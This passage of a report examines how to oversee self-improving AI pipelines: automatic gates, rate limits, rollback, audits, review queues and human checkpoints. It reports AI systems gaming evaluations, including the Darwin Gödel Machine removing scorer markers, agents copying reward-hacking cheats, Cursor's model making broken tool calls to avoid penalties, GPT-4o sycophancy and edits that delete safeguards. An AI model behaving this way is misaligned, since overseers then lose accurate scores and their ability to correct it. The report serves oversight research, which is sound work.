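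The decline can be gradual or sudden. When Shao and colleagues tracked models that trained on their own tasks, safety fell steadily. A simulated customer-service agent stayed safe for 50 rounds but was unsafe by round 60. The logs showed that between those rounds it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and started to associate refunds with good ratings. The test ran only every ten rounds and used ten questions, so nobody could have identified the cause without the logs.

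Simple repairs helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

### Safeguards that disappear behind other safeguards

Even a test for harm can miss a loss of safety. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents whose scaffolding contained four overlapping safeguards. One agent kept notes with several users' passwords, and its rules told it in different ways to check whose password it was using. If one rule is enough to prevent misuse, deleting another removes a backup but changes almost nothing that a test can measure.

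In one loop, the gate tested every edit for harm and still accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused passwords in 2.5% of runs. With a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, in the same scaffolding, misuse rose to 57.5% because that model needed a rule that the original model did not need. Two stronger models stayed at or below 5%.

In one simulated service, testing each edit on more tasks led loops to lose a safeguard, because the tests measured only task success. The safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points. All six loops that tested each edit on 20 tasks kept it, while all six that used 40 tasks lost it. The larger test was better at detecting gains in task success, including the gain from removing the safeguard.

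So and colleagues exposed the problem with a different test, which removed each remaining safeguard in turn and accepted an edit only if the agent stayed safe every time. All six loops with this gate stayed protected, compared with one of six where the gate checked only task success. In most of the 411 loops, the researchers planted the deletions themselves, so the results show how gates respond to lost safeguards but not how often agents delete them.

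### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure that reached the public. An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

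Offline tests generally looked good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. The trial was not an independent measurement, because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that training now rewarded. Some expert testers, whose assessments were independent, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

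The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. A full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The faulty weights were in use for about five days, even though the company was watching closely and had a previous version ready.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. Users can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but the harm from sustained flattery takes months to appear, so a loop that learns only from immediate feedback cannot correct for it.

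### How to make a loop observable

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposed changes can be arbitrary programs, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every change that improves the system and reject every change that doesn't. This limit holds even if the gate is kept secret. Exhaustive checking works if evaluation and the number of proposals are bounded, but it guarantees improvement only on the bounded score.

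Overseers therefore need some tests that the loop can neither edit nor train on. *Regimes* (2026) describes an improvement loop that is not allowed to rewrite its own diagnostic categories, and estimates that such a loop is about 80% measurement and 20% search. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends letting fixed mechanical checks overrule a judge model. In its experiments, four successive rounds of changes to the content of the judge's instructions brought no progress. But a mechanical check offers no protection if the agent can alter the check's input. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, removed the markers that its scoring program looked for.

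A held-out test also becomes less reliable as a pipeline repeatedly uses it to choose which version to keep. An overseer can keep a separate set of tasks that is never used for that choice.

Versioned logs let overseers trace a change in behaviour to the edit or event that caused it, but only if each entry records the exact prompt, code, weights and test version in use, and the agent cannot alter the entries.

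Random audits look for faults that nobody has written a test for. If a fault is present in a fraction p of changes, the chance that n independent audits find at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 2%, reaching 95% takes

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

or 149 audits. This assumes that an auditor always recognises the fault. If auditors notice it only 80% of the time, the number rises to 186, and for a fault in 0.5% of changes it is 598 even with perfect auditors.

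A pipeline that makes only a few hundred changes needs somewhat fewer audits. If four out of 200 changes are faulty, auditing 105 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. Audits can show that faults exist, but they don't remove them and can miss most of them. Among 1,000 changes with 20 faulty ones, 149 random audits would find about three. The selection must also be unpredictable, or the loop may learn to behave well only on the changes that will be audited.

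The timing of audits matters as much as their number. At ten audits a week, 149 audits take 15 weeks, during which a pipeline that edits itself nightly will change about a hundred times. The result would describe a mixture of versions, most of which had already been replaced.

Infrequent measurement can also hide an oscillation completely. With a gain of 1 and a delay of one round, the error in the corrective toy model repeats the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. An evaluation every third round could measure 0 each time while the true error swung between 1 and −1. Overseers need more than two measurements per cycle to detect a regular oscillation reliably, and at least one per edit to find which edit caused a sudden change.

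## Which limits on the rate of change keep a loop steady?

An operator can limit a self-modifying pipeline automatically, without a person approving each change. These limits fall into four kinds, and most pipelines combine several.

| What the limit restricts | Example | Main effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| How often the system may change | One edit every 15 steps | Adds delay, but shows the effect of one edit before the next |
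| How large a change may be | At most four edits to a document at once | Weakens the response to large errors |
| How much evidence a change needs | An edit only after repeated errors | Weakens the response to noise and adds some delay |
| Whether a change can be undone | Restoring the old prompt if errors rise | Shortens the time a bad change lasts |

### When an error should lead to an edit

If some feedback is false, an agent that edits its instructions after every reported error may discard a good rule, while one that waits may keep an outdated rule. Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, compared several ways of deciding when to edit. PID control is a standard industrial method that responds to the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). Xu turned each response into a gate that controls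 when a language model rewrites the prompt, but not what it writes.

The *proportional gate* calls for an edit as soon as the agent's answer disagrees with the feedback.

The *integral gate* keeps a running total A of the errors e, which fades by 10% a step:

A now = 0.9 × (A one step earlier) + e

It calls for an edit when A reaches 1.5, then resets A to zero. If each wrong answer counts as 1, reaching 1.5 takes a second error within six steps of the first. When the rule is right and 10% of the feedback is false, there is a 53% chance that no second false error follows the first within six steps.

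The *derivative gate* uses the same running total but saves the old prompt before each edit. After five steps with the new prompt, it restores the old one if the average error has risen by at least 0.15. When answers are either right or wrong, it restores the old prompt if the five steps after the edit contain at least one more error than the five before.

Xu tested the gates on three tasks of 120 steps each. In the first, the agent labels whole numbers from 1 to 10 red or blue depending on whether they are odd or even, and the rule reverses near steps 30, 60 and 90. In the second, it guesses a hidden number between 1 and 100 that occasionally jumps. In the third, the hidden number follows a smooth wave for about one and a half cycles. The share of false feedback was 0%, 10% or 20%, and Xu ran each combination with five random seeds.

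The comparisons included a fixed timetable and TextGrad, a published method for improving prompts. These are the results for the model Qwen3-14B with 10% false feedback. The average number of calls to the editing model is in brackets.

| When the prompt changes | Colour rule: accuracy | Jumping number: average error | Moving number: typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 47.8% (0) | 17.6 (0) | 19.4 (0) |
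| Every 15 steps | 68.5% (at most 8) | 12.2 (8) | 19.7 (8) |
| Proportional gate | 90.2% (20) | 4.7 (64) | 7.1 (110) |
| Integral gate | 89.7% (10) | 4.4 (39) | 6.8 (53) |
| Derivative gate | 83.3% (7) | 10.7 (19) | 9.8 (20) |
| TextGrad | 88.0% (about 35) | 5.2 (105) | 8.3 (165) |

The integral gate matched TextGrad's accuracy with about a third as many calls, but it did not edit much less often. TextGrad uses three calls per edit, so its 105 calls on the jumping number made 35 edits, while the gate made 39. The comparison with the proportional gate better supports an evidence threshold, because both gates use one call per edit. Waiting for errors to accumulate cut edits by 39% to 52% and hardly changed the results.

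The timing of edits also mattered. On the colour task, the derivative gate made about as many edits as the timetable but was 15 percentage points more accurate. The timetable may have done worse by chance, because the rule reversed near multiples of 15 steps, and an edit just before a reversal would leave the agent with the wrong rule for almost 15 steps.

Xu found the same general ordering at the other noise levels and with a larger model. The evidence is still slight because the study used toy tasks and five seeds and had a single author. The two models also had identical scores without edits, and Xu describes the predictions as deterministic in an appendix. So the experiment seems to test how well a model maintains a written rule, rather than how a full agent behaves when its prompt changes.

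### The cost of changing too slowly

A prompt that never changed was right about half the time on the colour task, because the rule kept reversing. On the moving-number task, editing on a timetable did no better than never editing. The number completed almost a fifth of a wave between edits.

The derivative gate had a similar problem. Its five-step wait allows at most 20 edits in a run, and it made all 20 in every run with the moving number, so the wait determined how often it made edits, rather than the evidence. Because this gate adds both a wait and a rollback, the results can't show whether the rollback helped.

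In the corrective toy model, if the target moves by v each round and the loop corrects a fraction k of the error, the error settles at v/k. With a target that moves two points a round, the agent ends up four points behind at k = 0.5 and 20 points behind at k = 0.1. Lowering k to make the loop more stable therefore increases the lag. If a size limit allows only one point of correction a round, the agent falls another point behind every round.

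A size limit is more dangerous when an error grows by itself. Suppose the number of bad notes in an agent's memory increases by 20% a round and the pipeline may delete at most ten a round. The pipeline can keep up with 40 bad notes, which produce eight more each round, but not with 60, which produce twelve. The dwell-time theorems set a minimum wait between changes, but a growing error or a changing task sets a maximum, and the minimum may be longer than the maximum, leaving no workable interval.

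### Limiting the size of an edit

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) limits how much each update can change a skill, which is a document of instructions that a frozen model reads before each task. A second model proposes additions, deletions and replacements. The system applies at most four of these edits per update at first and fewer later, and it keeps the new document only if it scores higher than the old one on a separate set of tasks.

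GPT-5.5 scored higher with the limit than without it: 87.1% versus 84.6% on search questions, 77.5% versus 75.7% on spreadsheet tasks, and 61.3% versus 57.3% on mathematics. These differences are small compared with the variation elsewhere in the study. In another comparison, the mathematics score was only 56.5% with a limit of four, and scores showed no clear trend across limits from one to 16.

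Another safeguard made a larger difference on spreadsheets. After each pass through the training tasks, Yang and colleagues compared the old and new documents on the same tasks and wrote the longer-term lessons into a section that ordinary edits could not change. Removing both this slow update and the editor's notes on which edits had worked lowered the spreadsheet score from 77.5% to 55.0%. The other two scores fell by less than two points.

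Limiting the size of each correction can keep oscillations from growing without ending them. In the toy model with a delay of one round and k = 1.2, the swings grow by about 10% a round without a limit. If each correction is capped at one point, an error that starts at 1, 1 repeats the cycle 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever.

Counting edits is also a poor measure of how much behaviour changes, since deleting one sentence can remove a safeguard.

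### How much evidence a change needs

An agent's score can change even when the agent doesn't. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, ran an unchanged DeepSeek agent four times on the same 40 coding tasks for each of three random seeds. The gaps between the best and worst scores for the three seeds were 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 percentage points. A gate that accepts any edit with an equal or higher score on such a test would accept an edit that has no effect at least half the time.

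Li and colleagues' own gate accepted edits that did not lower the score on a set of 20 tasks. In one run, the accepted edits left the agent 22.5 points worse on the 40 held-out tasks, although the unchanged agent also lost 10 points with that seed. They found that no editing method improved scores by more than this noise on every seed of all three models they tested.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate to SkillOpt. The gate counts the tasks an edit repairs and the tasks it breaks separately, then calculates the probability of a result at least as good if the edit were equally likely to repair a task or break one. That probability is 36% for five repairs and three breakages, and 0.4% for eight repairs and no breakages. The gate can also count a breakage as worse than a failure to repair.

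Wang and colleagues tested four models on five benchmarks. Under the original rule, accepted edits broke up to 45.6% of the tasks the agent had previously solved. The new gate lowered this rate in 19 of 20 cases, often to zero, and left it unchanged in the other. Final scores rose in all 20 cases, by 8.7 points on average, so the gate was not preventing breakages simply by rejecting every edit. Some of the original breakages were probably noise, since an agent that answers inconsistently can fail a task it solved earlier even without an edit.

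The test limits the risk of error for one comparison, not for a whole run. If each useless edit has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is over 99%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, divide a single error allowance among all the tests a pipeline will ever run. With a total allowance δ, the kth test may use

δ / (k × (k + 1))

These shares add up to at most δ, however many tests there are. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. By their theorem, the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't improve the score is at most 5%. This guarantee requires that each test be valid even though earlier results influenced the proposal, and that the pipeline be unable to alter the evaluator.

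In one experiment, a program chose settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds. A quick check on eight examples accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The stricter gate accepted none and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. Using a fresh 5% allowance for every test also kept out all harmful changes and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the stricter gate.

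The shrinking allowance also makes useful changes harder to accept. In a separate calculation, a test that detected a modest improvement 29% of the time with a 5% allowance detected it only 5% of the time with the smaller allowance given to the tenth test. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, such a pipeline will almost surely accept only finitely many changes. It would therefore eventually stop changing, even if the task changed later.

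### Undoing a change

Rollback limits how long a bad change lasts, if something detects the change and the old version still exists. *KARMA* (2026) describes an advertising agent that edits its own knowledge files. The system saves the files before each edit and restores them unless the validation score rises by at least 0.01.

*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a more lenient rule for rewriting an agent's scaffolding. The pipeline tolerates a drop in score of up to 0.12 and restores the best earlier version only after two rounds without improvement or a single drop of 0.25. This keeps the pipeline from discarding useful work after one unlucky test, but it also lets real damage last longer. The pipeline never delivers a version that scored below the starting one on the tasks used for editing.

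Restoring a prompt doesn't undo the other effects of a bad version, which may already have written notes into memory, sent emails or produced training data for its successor. Some models in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues never recovered from training on a faulty reward model.

### The same limits in weight training

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they can subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the model's distance from an earlier *reference model*. The usual measure of distance, *KL divergence*, compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) explains that the penalty is meant to keep the model's answers close to the kind that the reward model can score accurately.

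The penalty acts as corrective feedback. If it removes a fixed fraction of the model's drift each round, it limits how far a steady push from a flawed reward can move the model, much as fresh data limit a repeated bias. If the drift also grows on its own by 5% a round, the penalty must remove more than 5% a round for the model to settle. A weaker penalty may only slow the drift.

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) found that training without the usual limits on each step collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps, but that a strong enough penalty stabilised it. In a related set-up with a very weak penalty, the reward fell to zero around step 900. The paper attributes this to the penalty limiting the average distance but not the rare samples that cause extreme updates.

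Strong penalties can also limit learning. *ARMOR* (2026), which uses the best model so far as the reference, found that a very strong penalty kept training stable only by tying the model so closely to the reference that it couldn't improve. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) omits the penalty because it restricted learning. Ackermann and colleagues report that some developers have also dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann's group instead steers training away from regions where the reward changes steeply, which worked better than the distance penalty in their experiments.

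A *trust region* limits how far the model may move in one update. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) treats this limit as a penalty on distance from the previous version, separate from the penalty on distance from a fixed reference. A trust region, like any cap on step size, lowers the gain of each step but doesn't bound total drift. A penalty on distance from a reference has the same weakness if the reference is periodically replaced with the current model.

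*Clipping* is a common substitute for a trust region. It removes the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a set ratio, but *OR Else* (2026) notes that it doesn't by itself enforce a formal trust region. *Stale but Stable* proposes trust regions that adapt to the age of the data for training on out-of-date answers.

Developers can also keep the old model and compare it directly with its successor. Wu and colleagues did this with an image classifier. The first retrained version scored 11.9 points higher than the old model on 25,000 randomly drawn test images, so it passed the gate and replaced the old model. The next version had gained 0.4 points on the development images but did no better than its predecessor on a fresh random draw, so it failed the gate and the predecessor stayed in place.

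In a *staged release*, only some users get the new model at first. If 5% of users have it, their reactions supply a small part of the next round's data, which lowers the gain of the loop through users until the release widens. Staging also adds delay, which can be a problem when the company retrains on those reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Cursor releases new versions of its coding model every few hours partly to keep its training data current.

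| Limit | Lowers gain? | Adds delay? | Bounds the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on distance from a fixed reference | Yes | No | Yes, if strong enough |
| Trust region | Yes, for each step | No | No |
| Comparison with the old model | Yes, by rejecting doubtful changes | Yes, while testing | No, though it can limit a fall in the measured score |
| Staged release | Yes, while few users have the new model | Yes | No, but it limits how many users are affected |

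Automatic rollback can shorten the time a bad model stays in use, but neither Cursor nor OpenAI describes a release process that rolls back automatically. When OpenAI released a faulty GPT-4o update, people had to notice the problem and order a rollback.

### Wrong changes in good order

All these limits depend on the score that drives the loop. If an edit makes a judge model prefer eight more answers and reject none, it passes SAGE's test whether the answers are better or merely more flattering. A distance penalty has the same weakness. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward.

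Cursor's training loop taught its model two wrong lessons. The company at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a bad reward by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

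A smaller step size would have slowed the second change without altering its direction. Cursor noticed the change by monitoring how often the model edited code, which the reward did not discourage from falling, and then changed the reward. Slower change would have given the company more time to notice the decline, but only because it was measuring something other than the score.

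## Where would human checkpoints have to go?

Automatic limits can slow a pipeline that is heading the wrong way, but somebody still has to notice and correct its direction. A person can do this as an *approver*, who must agree before a change takes effect while the loop waits, or as a *monitor*, who watches the loop as it runs and corrects it afterwards.

### Approval and monitoring

Slow monitoring lets damage accumulate, whereas slow approval only delays progress. Suppose a pipeline runs ten rounds a day, and one of its edits introduces a fault that grows by 20% a round. If an approver takes a day to reject the edit, the pipeline loses a day of progress, but the fault never takes effect. If the edit goes live and a monitor discovers the fault a day later, the fault is about six times as large as it was at the start.

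In the toy models, proportional corrections that arrive d rounds late can control an error only if the error grows by a factor of less than 1 + 1/d each round. If a monitor takes up to half a day to respond and the pipeline runs ten rounds a day, corrections can arrive five rounds late, so the error must grow by less than 20% a round. If extra computing power lets the pipeline run twenty rounds a day, the same response time can delay corrections by ten rounds, and the limit falls to 10%.

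This rule doesn't apply to a monitor who can halt the pipeline and restore a clean version, because restoring removes the whole error, whatever its size. Restoring works only for damage that operators can undo.

While a proposed change waits for approval, the current version keeps running and any fault in it keeps growing. A repair that waits in the same queue as new features arrives late. Operators can avoid this delay by requiring approval only for moves to a new version, and letting the person on duty or an automatic alarm trigger an immediate return to an approved one.

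Rejected work can also influence other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how agents behave when they can see a record of their teammates' work. Cheating meant passing an automated check without properly doing the task. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. Most also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

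Self-modifying pipelines often draw on records of earlier failures for their next proposal, as the Infinity Machine does. Vaid's results suggest that someone should review work before other agents can read it, and that rejected cheats should stay out of the shared record. Vaid did not test whether agents pass on cheats through edits to their own scaffolding, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

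Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a hundred agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference. A trick for earning credit with empty proofs spread among them, and the contest collapsed in about half an hour, before people read the complaints that some agents had filed. A daily audit is too slow to stop a failure like this and can only establish what went wrong.

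### The review queue

Approval works only if reviewers keep up. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random moments, reviews vary widely in length, and a team handles one change at a time. The average time from a change's arrival to a decision is then

average days per change = 1 / (changes the team can review a day − changes that arrive a day)

For a team that can review ten changes a day, this gives:

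| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review | Decisions that take more than a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 | 14% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 | 61% |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 | 90% |

Increasing the load from 9.5 to 9.9 changes a day adds only 4% to the work, but the average decision takes five times as long. The team can't use a quiet morning to review changes that will arrive in the afternoon, so a nearly full schedule leaves little time to clear a backlog. At ten or more arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit. If every review took the same amount of time, the longest waits in the table would roughly halve, but the team could still review only ten changes a day.

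*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the same model with several reviewers to the requests that agents send to people. A designer who decides which actions need approval must also decide how many people will review them. Under the framework, oversight is ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which people can still reverse an action. The system must therefore deny an action by default when nobody can answer in time. This default is safe for a new change but would also block an urgent repair, which is another reason to let operators restore an approved version without waiting.

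AI-written code may take more of reviewers' time than the number of changes suggests. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. If reviewing time rises in proportion, a team that could handle ten changes a day can handle about 8.9. If eight changes arrive each day, the average time to a decision then rises from half a day to just over a day. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Haider and Zimmermann analysed 19,450 comments on agents' code and found that, besides whether the code worked, reviewers frequently raised documentation, style, testing and security.

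Hiring more reviewers helps for a limited time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with fields such as patent examination and court filings, notes that hiring raises review capacity linearly at best, while the load can grow at a compound rate. If a pipeline starts at eight changes a day and that number grows by 10% a month, a team that can review ten a day falls behind in the third month. Doubling the team postpones that by about seven months.

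A checkpoint on every change therefore tends to slow the pipeline to the speed at which reviewers can read carefully. If managers insist on keeping the pipeline's pace, reviewers have to read less, and approval tends to become a formality.

### What reviewers catch

Open-source software offers some evidence of how often people review agents' work when review is optional. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that AI agents had submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Among the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 31% by both AI and people, and 10% only by people, so people left a recorded review on about 16% of all the pull requests.

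These figures overstate the difference that AI authorship makes. In projects with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' submissions and 31% of those written by people. But about a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of their comments on human work. The counts don't measure how carefully people reviewed the code, since the remaining comments include short ones such as "thanks" and some developers may read code without leaving a record.

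*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a more direct test. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before many actions, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most requests probably concerned safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, in which one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

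The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They blocked only six commands that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This evidence comes from the vendor, which was promoting the feature, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code. It also concerns single commands, which people approve in seconds. By contrast, users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with a stream of small ones. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

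Reviewers may also be inattentive because they trust the code too much. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which developers placed too much trust in AI-written code and rated it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. A reviewer with that belief would miss faults even when rested.

### Why reviewing less can catch more

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending a reviewer more approval requests makes them worse at reviewing, because each request uses up some of their attention. Designers of approval systems often overlook this. In the paper's experiments and model, safety was highest when the system sent people only some of its actions.

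Reviewing fewer changes can catch more faults, but only if a reliable screen selects which changes to review. Suppose 100 changes arrive each day. A reviewer who reads all of them catches 10% of the faulty ones, while a reviewer who reads only ten catches 80% of those that are faulty. If an automatic screen puts 70% of the day's faulty changes in that group of ten, the second reviewer catches 56% of all the faulty changes. If the screen does no better than chance, the group contains 10% of the faulty changes and the second reviewer catches only 8%.

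*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more misbehaviour than reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment tested staged covert misbehaviour, not ordinary code review. Even a 1% false-alarm rate can overwhelm a small team. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, 10,000 actions a day produce about 100 false alarms and at most ten real ones.

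Operators can measure whether their reviewers are coping. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer and regular tests with planted errors. When the load exceeds the maximum, the operator has to slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Tests without many planted errors give only a rough estimate of the reviewers' detection rate. If reviewers catch 45 out of 50, their true rate could plausibly be between 78% and 97%.

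### Ranking the places

Human approval is most useful where a mistake would greatly affect later rounds, be hard to undo and be unlikely to show up in routine tests. No experiment appears to have compared the possible checkpoints directly, so the ranking here rests on argument and on the cases in earlier sections.

Take a company whose pipeline improves a coding agent and proposes about 60 changes a day. Its review team can handle ten.

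| What changes | How often | Effect on later rounds | Can operators undo a mistake? | Do routine tests reveal it? | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator | 1 a day | Decides which later changes survive | Only by scoring past changes again | No | Approval |
| Permissions and compute | 1 a day | Sets what agents can reach and how fast the loop runs | They can withdraw access, but not always its effects | Rarely | Approval of increases |
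| The model that does research | 1 a month | Affects every later proposal | They can withdraw the model, but its work remains | Partly | Approval |
| The reward and the rules for admitting training data | 1 a day | Shapes every later version of the weights | Yes, if they keep the old weights | Often not | Approval |
| The code that proposes changes | 2 a day | Affects every later edit, but the evaluator still screens them | Usually | Slowly | Approval, or audit if reviewers are short |
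| Batches of training data | 5 a day | Small for one batch, large if a bias repeats | Yes, if they keep the old weights | Partly | Audit |
| Ordinary prompts and tools | 50 a day | Usually small | Usually | Often | Audit, with automatic rollback |

The first human checkpoint would have to go at the evaluator because its errors affect everything it scores and can't be detected from its own scores, as with the Infinity Machine's reversed score. To approve a new evaluator without reading every line of it, the company can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 outputs and have a reviewer read the ones on which they disagree, perhaps 30. That comparison misses errors the two versions share, so experts also need to score some of the outputs independently.

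Permissions rank second because an agent that gains permission to edit the evaluator or the logs can bypass every other checkpoint. Compute ranks alongside them because more compute makes rounds faster, which leaves every monitor further behind. Reducing either seldom needs approval, and operators should be able to do it immediately.

When a laboratory puts a new model to work on research, it changes the source of all later proposals. This happens rarely enough that the laboratory can review each new model thoroughly. It should decide whether to use the model for research separately from whether to release it to customers, because a model that is safe for customers may still raise the gain of the research loop. Withdrawing the model later would not remove the code it wrote or the data it produced.

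For training, reviewers can approve the reward and the rules for admitting data, then audit samples of that data. Approving every release would be impractical for a company like Cursor, which can retrain its model about every five hours. Reviewing nearly five releases a day would take up about half the time of a team that can do ten reviews a day. Reviewers also have to approve the changes in combination, since OpenAI blamed a combination of changes for its faulty GPT-4o update.

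The code that proposes changes need not be the top priority for human checkpoints, even though editing it is what makes self-improvement recursive. If a sound evaluator rejects bad edits, a worse proposer mostly wastes effort. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, selection by the evaluator could account for most of the progress. The argument fails if the evaluator has weaknesses, since a better proposer may also be better at exploiting them.

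Reviewers couldn't keep up with every ordinary edit, and most are easy to reverse, so tests, sampling and rollback suit these edits better. Small edits can still add up, as the three safeguard deletions did in *Masked Erosion*. A person who approved those edits one by one could have made the same mistake as the automatic gate. The company therefore also needs an occasional human checkpoint that covers the total difference between the current agent and the last fully reviewed version.

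With this division, about five changes a day need approval, and the average decision takes 0.2 days. If approvals always come first, the team might also manage four audits a day. At that rate, it would take 37 working days to complete the 149 audits needed for a 95% chance of finding a fault present in 2% of changes. Any fault that could do lasting harm sooner than that has to be checked for at approval or by its own automatic test. The calculation assumes that all reviews take about the same effort. A new research model might need a week of testing, so a separate team should do it to avoid delaying all the other reviews.

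### Published proposals

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to work with AI developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to develop risk thresholds and procedures for monitoring and escalation. It defines recursive self-improvement as a system making itself meaningfully more capable and then using the improved version to make further improvements. Human approval of each new research model would come between these two steps.

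The institute says there is broad agreement that such systems are a security risk, but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The distinction matters because reviewers would have far more to read than they could manage if the definition covered every AI-assisted edit.

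A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), proposes more specific rules. It criticises the proposals of OpenAI and Anthropic for starting from a model's capabilities and catastrophic risks without breaking down the loop itself. It would divide AI research systems into five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No extra limits |
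| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Restricted resources and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development, and international assessment of experiments |

The commentary adds four "gates" that restrict an AI's authority to modify itself and do original research, control its access to key resources, stop one system from running the whole loop including its own evaluation, and require human approval for all major changes at deployment. The gates cover much the same places as the ranking above. But approval at deployment comes late for a model that has already been doing research inside the company. The proposal also leaves open how many changes would count as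 major, and so how many reviewers the last gate would need.

### The case against human checkpoints

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues against having people routinely review agents' code. It contends that reviewers approve code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their approval gives no real assurance, and that waiting for review delays everyone else. The paper proposes that an independent agent review the code instead, with people stepping in only when agents flag uncertainty or a change crosses a stated risk threshold.

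The evidence on fatigue supports this for routine changes, and the proposal still leaves people in charge of the riskiest ones. Its weak point is the assumption that the reviewing agent is independent of the agent that wrote the code. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of the faults the two agents do not share, but only 20% of those they do. If half of all faults are shared, it catches 55% overall. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. This also suggests that AI and human reviewers are not yet interchangeable, although a suggestion can be correct even if nobody adopts it.

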